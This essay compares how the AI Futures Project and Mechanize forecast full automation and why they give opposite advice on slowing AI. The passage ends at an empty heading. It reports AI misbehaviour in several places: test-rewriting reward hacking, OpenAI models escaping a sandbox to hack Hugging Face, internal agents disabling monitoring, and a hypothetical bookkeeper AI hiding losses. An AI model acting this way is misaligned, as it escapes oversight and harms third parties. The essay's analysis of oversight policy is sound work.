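# Why similar automation forecasts lead to opposite policy advice on slowing AI

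## Who are the two groups, and what does each advise?

The AI Futures Project and Mechanize are small American organisations whose leading members expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over nearly all paid work and the economy to grow extraordinarily fast, but they give opposite advice. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, wants the US and Chinese governments to slow the most advanced AI development. Mechanize is a San Francisco company that builds training material for AI systems. Its three founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, regard full automation as inevitable, want it sooner, and started the company to help bring it about.

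The split over slowing AI must come from something other than whether machines will replace workers. Even under the slowdown that the AI Futures Project recommends, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their introduction to a podcast interview with the project's director. Nobody whose main aim was to protect jobs would propose that. This differs from many arguments over slowing AI, in which one side thinks the technology will transform the world and the other thinks it is overhyped.

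### The AI Futures Project

Lawfare introduces Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as the executive director of the AI Futures Project. He made his name as a forecaster with a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which forecast AI's development year by year. He had planned to continue until machines matched people in general ability, but published the forecast only as far as 2026. The organisation has a small research staff and relies on donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, an unofficial wiki page. It also runs tabletop exercises in which people from universities, technology firms and public policy play through its scenarios.

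The project became famous with *AI 2027*, a scenario it released in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The scenario was their best guess, based on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. It ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it has had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance.

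Scenario writers have to decide what each company and government does next, which exposes gaps that a single headline probability would hide. But a long chain of specific events is unlikely to come true as a whole, even when every link is plausible. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each all happen only about 35% of the time. It therefore makes more sense to judge *AI 2027* by its general direction than by whether each event arrives on schedule. Alexander rates its direction highly, though he co-wrote the scenario and so isn't an independent judge. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he credits it with predicting the rise and quick takeover of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software largely by themselves) in early 2026.

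In July 2026 the team published a sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. In the announcement, they describe it as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and as the least bad plan they know of. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so the year in the title is a target, not a forecast. Tremlett (2026), a forum thread about the plan that is also titled *AI 2040*, lists six authors: Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Four of them also wrote *AI 2027*. "The scenario authors" below means this team across both works.

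### Mechanize

Mechanize's founders come from the same small community of AI forecasters. In 2022 Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that studies what drives AI progress and how it may affect the economy, and Barnett and Erdil worked there as researchers. The three announced Mechanize in April 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* reports that Besiroglu wrote on X that the company's purpose was "the full automation of all work", and that the company's own announcement extended this goal to the whole economy. Its backers include former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

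Mechanize builds simulated workplaces called reinforcement learning environments. It doesn't train models itself, but AI companies use its environments to train theirs. In each environment, an AI agent gets an assignment that a software engineer might get, such as adding a feature, deploying an application, or finding a bug. The agent works through a series of actions, and the environment grades the result. Training uses the grade as a reward, adjusting the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high grade. Over many attempts, the model gets better at the job.

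Much of the difficulty is in making the simulated job resemble a real one. Code is easy to grade with a software test, but a lot of office work has no such test. In its launch statement, Mechanize says the simulations should eventually cover long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordination with other people, and changing priorities when something gets in the way. Earlier environments lacked internet access, realistic software tools and any way for several agents to work together, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. To address these gaps, Mechanize combines richer simulations with recorded examples of people doing the work. It aims to build a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that a firm could add to a team much as it would a new colleague.

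The founders plan to automate software engineering first and eventually the rest of the economy. They are betting that most of AI's value lies in automating ordinary labour, in contrast to the popular picture of "geniuses in a data center" who transform the world through research. The contrast matters because the scenario authors worry mainly about research.

The launch drew criticism from people who worry about AI risk, and Dyos (2025) collected some of their reactions for Fortune in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu that his plan was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI" and called him a traitor. That accusation makes sense only in light of his work at Epoch AI, which Fortune describes as an industry watchdog. Critics had thought he was scrutinising the AI race, and now he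 was joining it. Elmore objected to his plan without disputing his forecast. In their announcement, quoted by Asian Lite (2025), the founders had presented the company as a benefit to humanity because the explosive growth that would follow complete automation could produce "vast abundance".

By early 2026 Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. In August the news site Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with the firm, which had about 35 people. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, four people familiar with the talks gave the figure and warned that the terms could still change. Some of Mechanize's staff would move to Google, which would also license its technology non-exclusively, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026).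 Large technology companies like such deals partly because they avoid the antitrust scrutiny that full acquisitions tend to attract. Google had made a similar deal with the coding startup Windsurf a year earlier.

The deal has since gone through. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese account of a second Business Insider report, dates the news to 12 September. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, from August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly followed him. They work mostly on mid-training, the stage between a model's initial training on vast amounts of text and its final tuning. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. Sina says the company has lost its founding team but names no new employer for Barnett or Erdil. It also describes the financial terms as public but gives only the $1.5 billion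 figure from the earlier talks, which is best read as what the two sides were discussing in August.

Besiroglu now works at one of the companies that the scenario authors want governments to slow down. His financial stake in faster automation is a good reason to check the founders' arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that those arguments are wrong.

### What each side recommends

The scenario authors recommend deliberately slowing development of the most capable AI. The United States and China would strike a deal that each could verify, ban runaway intelligence explosions and put off superintelligence until 2040. They would spend the years before then making AI systems safe, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The proposal includes a temporary pause in frontier work. The authors also want open research and outside oversight of what happens inside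 AI companies. They do not ask for a permanent halt, and they want the wealth that AI could bring: "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor.

Mechanize's founders recommend moving towards full automation without deliberate delay. Besiroglu put this most bluntly at a 2025 event in San Francisco, saying that the company wanted a fully automated economy and wanted to "make that happen as fast as possible". Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) relays the remark from the New York Times. The founders have explained their reasoning in essays, but much of their advice is by example, as they have set about building the technology they think people should build.

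### Five ideas that the dispute turns on

*Full automation* is the state in which machines can do virtually every job that people are now paid to do. The definition concerns what machines are able to do, so some people might still work in a fully automated economy, because customers prefer a human priest or footballer or because the law requires a human judge.

*Superintelligence* requires more than full automation. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes it as AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Competent but unremarkable machines could fully automate an economy without any of them being superintelligent. Someone could therefore welcome full automation but want to delay superintelligence, and the scenario authors' plan comes close to that position.

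An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research enough to compress many years of progress into a short time. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes twelve months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of the research behind the next. The second generation then takes six months, the third takes three months, and the fourth takes six weeks. All four arrive in under two years, instead of the four years they would take at a constant pace. If each generation speeds up research by only 10%, the four take about 42 months, which few people would call an explosion. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends heavily on the size of the speedup and on anything that might limit it, such as a shortage of computer chips or experiments that take a fixed time to run.

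*Misalignment* means an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding agent might earn its reward whenever a program passes its tests. The developers want it to fix the program, but rewriting the tests also earns the reward, and training may strengthen that habit instead. This is a nuisance in a coding exercise, but the fear is that a far more capable system with unintended goals would resist correction, or even seize power to pursue them. A system that faithfully helps a criminal is a separate problem, usually called misuse.

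A disputed claim is a *crux* for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their advice. Suppose someone favours delay and puts the chance of a violent AI takeover at one in ten, but new evidence persuades her that it is one in ten thousand. If she then stops supporting delay, the probability was a crux for her. If she still wants delay, perhaps because she would mind people peacefully handing control to machines almost as much, then it wasn't a crux, and even years of debate about the probability might not change her advice.

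## How similar are their forecasts?

The two groups agree on what a fully automated economy would look like and roughly how fast it would grow. They disagree about when it will arrive and whether AI will automate AI research well before other work.

### The end state and the growth rate

In a 2025 podcast recorded with Erdil at Epoch AI, Barnett said he expected AI to do essentially all the ordinary mental and physical tasks that people now do to create value. Kokotajlo also thinks that no job is safe on technical grounds. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü on one of his interviews, he expects people to keep only jobs that the law protects, such as judging, and jobs where customers want a human, such as care work. Both exceptions are compatible with full automation.

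The forecasts differ more on how intelligent the machines will be. Barnett and Erdil mostly describe a huge supply of competent but unremarkable AI workers. The scenario also forecasts superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 even under Plan A.

The growth forecasts are close. In April 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu expected the economy to double every year or two, which means annual growth of between 41% and 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. In Plan A, output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, doubling every thirteen or fourteen months. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, countries then hold growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading the permits. In a footnote to the plan, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output rises roughly 200-fold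 during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

Plan A's figures assume that governments have deliberately limited AI progress and robot production. According to the footnote, growth would otherwise be higher. Plan A therefore implies faster growth in an unrestricted world than the founders forecast, perhaps much faster. Barnett is less confident than his colleagues, and told Erdil he was only 70% or 80% sure that cheap AI as good as humans at everything would push growth above 30% a year.

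### Why the dates are hard to compare

Forecasters in this dispute attach dates to different events. The scenario authors' main milestone is the *automated coder*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point and still employ many engineers, because the definition only concerns which it would give up if it had to choose. The milestone also covers only software engineering. Fully automating AI research is harder because it also requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

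*Top-expert-dominating AI*, another of the project's terms, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other forecasters ask when AI could do all remote work, which is a similar milestone, though it only requires AI to match ordinary employees. Definitions of remote work also vary. One covers 99% of the jobs that people do entirely remotely, and another covers every job that someone could in principle do remotely, including the last 1%, which might take years to automate.

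Full automation includes physical work too, which requires capable robots. A forecast of economic growth has to allow for the time firms take to adopt the technology. The same person could expect the automated coder in 2028, automation of remote work in 2035 and full automation in 2045. If someone else also expected full automation in 2045, comparing that date with the first person's 2028 date would make them seem to disagree by seventeen years, when they agree about full automation.

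Subtracting a standard number of years doesn't solve this, because the groups also disagree about the gaps between milestones. After the 2023 dialogue discussed below, Kokotajlo guessed that AI would become able to do nearly all remote work and nearly all physical work within the same year, possibly the same month, though actually replacing workers would take longer. Someone who expects robotics to be slow could put those two abilities decades apart.

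### The dates

The clearest comparison comes from November 2023, when Kokotajlo and Erdil held a written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. All three estimated how long it would take until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Each gave a median, the time by which they thought this was as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo's was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Kokotajlo, who later became a scenario author, and Erdil, who later became a Mechanize founder, therefore differed by a factor of ten.

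Kokotajlo later described a test that he and Erdil came up with over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't program, but he has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. They asked when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need to build and run most of those experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, while Erdil, as Kokotajlo understood him, thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. Given what coding agents can do in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast looks much better.

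Erdil has since shortened his forecasts. On the Epoch AI podcast, he conceded that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about the leading AI companies' revenue, and said he had learned more from the revenue. He now gave about 30 years until AI could do any job that could in principle be remote, and about 35 years until economic growth exceeded 5% for a couple of years in a row. Barnett's answer to the growth question was 10 to 15 years. People sometimes misquote these two growth forecasts as forecasts of when AI will match human workers. Barnett's median for growth above 30% was 20 years or slightly more, partly because he doubted that human-level AI would be enough to produce it.

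In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil estimated that a "drop-in remote worker" able to do "literally everything" a person can do remotely would arrive around 2045. Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. On the Epoch AI podcast, also in 2025, Erdil gave 30 years for nearly the same milestone, or about 2055. The ten-year gap between his answers suggests that these numbers are rough impressions. *AI Startup Mechanize Aims to Replace All Professional Roles*, a secondhand account of the founders' New York Times interview that year, gives a joint range of 10 to 30 years for full automation of labour, which is wide enough to include most of their individual answers.

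The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They left the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year, which can come before the median when a forecaster gives some weight to much later dates. Between the start of 2026 and April, his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected.

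The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update shows how Kokotajlo arrives at such a date. Its simplest model uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that this factor is 2 today, that it will be 20 when the automated coder arrives, and that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the model puts the automated coder's arrival in spring 2028.

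The starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speedup in an internal survey, while a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting the same calculation from 1.2 gives spring 2029, and from 1.04 gives spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months, with Kokotajlo's starting value, also gives early 2030. The forecast of coding automation around the end of the decade therefore holds even with quite large errors in the inputs, provided the trend continues. It does not cover how long automating the rest of the economy would take.

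The same update compares events with *AI 2027* and finds them moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also clarifies that the team's forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. If the team's own policy succeeded, the forecast dates would therefore be wrong, but this would not discredit the forecast.

The newest forecasts come from a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Erdil, who now also works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel's summary doesn't define the term, so the date may or may not include physical work. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. In his July interview with Rodriguez, his median for full automation of AI research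 was the end of 2028, so he has moved it about a year earlier in four months. Barnett and Besiroglu appear to have last given public dates in 2025.

Others made similar changes that month, after a METR report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi considers automated AI research in 2027 a little less likely than not and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks much of the evidence had been public for months, which would make the sudden shift partly a delayed reaction.

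| Forecaster | Stated | Exact milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | 4 years (2027) |
| Cotra | November 2023 | Same | 13 years (2036) |
| Erdil | November 2023 | Same | 40 years (2063) |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028, most likely year 2027 |
| Barnett | 2025 | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row | 10–15 years (2035–2040) |
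| Erdil | 2025 | Same | About 35 years (2060) |
| Barnett | 2025 | Economic growth above 30% | 20 years or slightly more (2045 or later) |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI could do any job that could in principle be remote | About 30 years (2055) |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Drop-in remote worker that can do "literally everything" | About 2045 |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | Same | About 2040 |
| Mechanize's founders | 2025, secondhand | Full automation of labour | 10–30 years (2035–2055) |
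| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation, not further defined | Median 2040 |
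| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Same | About 20% |

The gap has narrowed since 2023, mostly because Erdil moved his date from about 2063 to 2055 or 2045, and then to 2040. Kokotajlo's dates have stayed within a few years of where they began. On the Epoch AI podcast, Barnett asked whether a forecaster whose every revision brings the date closer should anticipate the next revision and move the date now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his view often enough to suspect a bias. He has since moved his date earlier again, so Barnett's question now has more force.

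In the April 2025 interview, Besiroglu explained why he and Erdil expected later dates. Over about a decade, the computing power behind the largest AI models had grown by nine or ten factors of ten, and AI had gained a major new ability roughly every three years, starting with game-playing, then language, then abstract reasoning. Full automation of remote work might need several more, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images and other media as people do. But computing power could grow by only three or four more factors of ten before data centres and chip factories took up a sizable share of the world's output. At the past rate of roughly one new ability for every three factors of ten, that growth would bring about one more.

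Patel objected that reasoning had needed very little extra computing power once good language models existed, and that autonomy might need just as little. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seems to have needed so little only in hindsight, because it rests on years of earlier work. His argument also depends on what counts as one ability, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

He did say that some things would change his mind, for example an AI that could download an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam and finish it without any guides to the game in its training data. In the same interview, Erdil thought AI was still very far from that. By November 2026, Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam within the next year. If he is right, and the AI does it without having seen guides, the founders will soon have what one of them has already called a substantial reason to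 expect faster progress.

### What AI automates first

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate coding and AI research first. He expects the resulting systems to improve themselves until they reach superintelligence, with mass unemployment beginning between 2028 and 2030, according to Sözcü. Present systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, which holds them back in most jobs. He puts AI research first partly because it can generate huge amounts of its own data. Once AI does the research, he expects it to fix such weaknesses fairly quickly, so that it can do the remaining jobs too.

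Mechanize's founders also plan to start with software, so the groups agree that coding will be automated early. They disagree about whether this will quickly lead to the automation of everything else. Besiroglu told Patel that talk of an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He expects AI to transform the economy through a similar combination of changes.

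Barnett and Erdil add a reason to expect ordinary work to be hard to automate. Evolution has had a very long time to refine the skills that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects, but it never selected anyone for chess. Erdil pointed out that chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing, through bigger computers and better software, to get from a decent club player's level to a world champion's. Such a wide range among humans suggests that even the best are far from any limit, so machines can overtake them easily. Barnett suggested that assembling flat-pack furniture, which almost anyone can do, would be a better test for AI. The argument is a version of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, and it implies that AI will master mathematics long before it can do a plumber's job.

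Jobs also combine many skills. Erdil's example was the travel agent, who spends only a small part of the day booking flights and hotels, so an AI that can book a flight doesn't replace her. By the same reasoning, an AI that writes excellent code doesn't necessarily replace an AI researcher. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AI replacing researchers soon after it can write excellent code.

In the November conversation, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about the likelihood of a *software-only singularity*, an intelligence explosion that needs no additional chips and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance within three years and said Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%. The order of automation matters for policy because a company that automates its own research first could pull far ahead before the public notices.

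Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than he thought they would. Both believe that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion is enough for the world to need a serious plan. Their views were much further apart in 2023, when one man's forecast was ten times the other's. They still disagree about which future is likely. Plan A describes a slowed-down world with no intelligence explosion, output that roughly doubles every year, and AI that spreads through the whole economy before anyone builds superintelligence. Mechanize's founders expect roughly the same without any treaty. Yet Plan A's slowed-down world still automates work faster than Erdil expects without a slowdown. Only 8% of Americans in it still have jobs by 2036–37, a few years before his median date for full automation.

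## Does it matter whether AI research is automated before other work?

Governments usually regulate a new technology when it reaches customers, which works well if the public gets each new system soon after its makers do. The two groups disagree about whether AI will develop that way, because they disagree about whether an AI company can automate its own research long before AI takes over other jobs. If it can, the company might spend months using the most capable system in the world to help build the next one before anyone outside uses the current one. This possibility is a central reason the scenario authors want oversight inside AI companies as well as rules for their products.

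### If research comes first

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their own research first. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that they plan to do this because it would let them go faster. In the scenario he described, superintelligence arrives while most people outside the company are still working much as they do today. Physical limits start to matter only after that. The company needs robots to earn money in the physical world, so it buys car factories, or partners with their owners, and converts the factories to make robots. At first it also hires huge numbers of people, including unskilled workers whom its AI coaches by phone.

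In this sequence, the important decisions come before the visible changes. Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best models. Copies of a model share its values, so he counts about ten "minds" that would decide almost everything. Nobody currently knows how to specify those values reliably. If developers solve that problem, a small group inside a few companies could choose the values, and outsiders might not find out until it was too late to object.

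A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would come too late here. Governments would need to know what unreleased systems can do, how much research those systems carry out, and what stops them from escaping or sabotaging the work. They would also want outside evaluators inside the companies, because a company racing its rivals has reasons to underestimate its own risks. Kokotajlo says companies could make their models harder to steal by keeping research teams apart and restricting access to the models, but mostly hold back because this would slow them down relative to competitors. A rule that bound every company would remove much of that disadvantage.

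### If ordinary work keeps pace

Mechanize's founders also expect AI to automate software early, but they think a shortage of data on how people do real work and of chips for experiments will then hold research back. A company can't multiply either as quickly as it can copy an AI researcher. Progress therefore depends on the rest of the economy, which has to build more data centres and chip factories and put AI to work in ordinary jobs, where it earns money and produces data. They expect AI to take over one job after another, with the systems in a company's laboratory never getting far ahead of the ones it sells.

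In such a world, people can learn from failures while they are still small. Suppose an AI bookkeeper sometimes hides a firm's losses. Auditors catch it at a few hundred firms, customers sue, insurers raise their premiums, and the developer fixes the fault before anyone gives a similar system control of a bank. OpenAI has defended broad release in much the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safety to car safety. Better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made driving safer without stopping people from driving. On this view, policy should focus on products and how people use them. Rules for unreleased systems would add little, because no company would have one far more capable than the public systems.

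An incident in July 2026 suggests that product rules are not enough even then. OpenAI was testing two models in a supposedly isolated environment when they broke out, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had not released one of the two models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attack also happened without an intelligence explosion, so someone who fully accepts the founders' sequence still has a reason to want rules for internal testing.

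The aftermath looks more like the correction that the founders' sequence allows. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger controls. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under public nuisance and unfair competition law, asking a judge to make it change its practices. His claims are allegations, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" keeps anyone from knowing the full extent of the violations, as the Associated Press reports in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

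The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside the company, but there would be no outside victim to complain if an AI system switched off the monitoring on its developer's own computers. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported a similar problem in October, when it found that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to find and disclose it.

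### Can research run ahead of the economy?

Besiroglu and Erdil gave Patel two main reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. One is diminishing returns. Suppose a company runs AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Each time they make the software twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many of them. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes in three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much, the doubled workforce needs one and a half times as long, and progress slows. If it takes exactly twice as much, doublings arrive at a steady pace.

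Besiroglu had studied this question in several areas of software, including computer vision and language models. He said the estimates left it unclear whether progress would accelerate or merely stay exponential. This is a weak argument against an explosion because acceleration remains possible.

His other reason is that research takes experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. In traditional software, efficiency has improved by about 30% a year, roughly in step with hardware. AI algorithms began to improve faster when companies started using much more computing power. Important advances also tend to come from companies with many chips, and some, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways to use more computing power. If computing power and thought each depend on the other, adding a vast amount of thought without adding chips soon stops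 helping. Erdil compared this to an army with excellent leadership and only 100 soldiers.

Patel wasn't convinced that rising computing power had caused the better algorithms, and pointed out that OpenAI had once overtaken Google DeepMind with far fewer chips. He also argued that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. His most useful evidence was an informal survey by Kokotajlo, who had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computing power. They said about a third of their normal progress.

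Kokotajlo chose a thirtieth because he supposed that AI researchers would work thirty times faster than people. With the same chips as before, the AI researchers would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each day's worth of thought. If each day's worth of thought yielded a third of the normal progress, research would still go ten times faster, which is more than the scenario authors' sequence requires.

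Erdil replied that the researchers were each considering only their own work. A scientist who loses most of her chips can still use ideas from colleagues who kept theirs, but if the whole industry lost most of its chips, nobody would have those ideas to share. No one has tested the effect of an industry-wide loss. Besiroglu thought the existing data were "really just quite poor", a criticism that applies to his side's evidence as much as to Kokotajlo's survey.

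The order in which the founders expect work to be automated also depends on when they expect it to happen. Patel asked how likely an explosion driven by software alone would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027. Besiroglu answered "quite high," because computing power would have had little time to grow, so better software must have produced most of the progress. Kokotajlo's latest forecast puts fully automated AI research, a similar though not identical milestone, in the same year. Even the lower odds that Erdil gives a software-only explosion justify looking inside AI companies if doing so places little burden on them, whether or not those odds justify slowing the companies down.

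### How much AI research does AI already do?

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information as "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. This uncertainty is a reason for disclosure, because outsiders who wait for clear public signs may see them only after the explosion has begun.

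In September 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far, rating its AI research and development on a scale created by Epoch AI, the founders' former institute. The scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked at level 4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, but none reached level 5.

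Anthropic itself measured the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads, using internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for the method alone to explain, but the exact figure is less reliable than the upward trend.

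The figure also measures a share of work, not a speedup. If the 26% took no time and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people still have to supervise the part that AI leads. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes so much of the code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This supports the founders' point that speeding up one input soon exposes a shortage of another. The shortage here, though, is of human attention, and a company can relieve it by letting AI review the code too, which would speed up research but weaken oversight.

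Anthropic's monitoring figures show how far that has already gone. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases, or one for every 2,000 records flagged. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but an outsider can judge that only by examining how the monitors select cases.

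*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and third parties routinely track how much of the research AI does, whether it advances capabilities faster than safety, and whether oversight keeps up. Anthropic estimates that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs more human thought than computing power. Regular figures from several companies could show a trend, which one week's figures can't.

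### What the law requires

California already regulates how AI developers use their own models internally. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively within the company.

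The company must then send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The company must publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others, so a company that keeps its best model for its own research owes the public no report on it.

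The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its duties on internal use are nearly identical to California's, and an amendment matching California's rule added the three-monthly summaries, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York gives its regulator slightly more control. A company that wants a different schedule for its summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But New York's legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law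 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California protects employees who report serious dangers.

Both laws require a company to explain how it approaches using outside evaluators, but not to admit any. The reporting duties don't cover how much of a company's research is automated. Both laws also define a critical incident narrowly. If an unreleased model hacked another company, injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

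These timetables suit the founders' sequence better than the scenario's. If an explosion fitted ten years of progress into six months, five years of it would happen in the three months between summaries, so a regulator who received every report on time could still be years behind. California's 15 days would cover about ten months of progress at today's pace, and New York's 72 hours about two months.

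### Evaluators inside the companies

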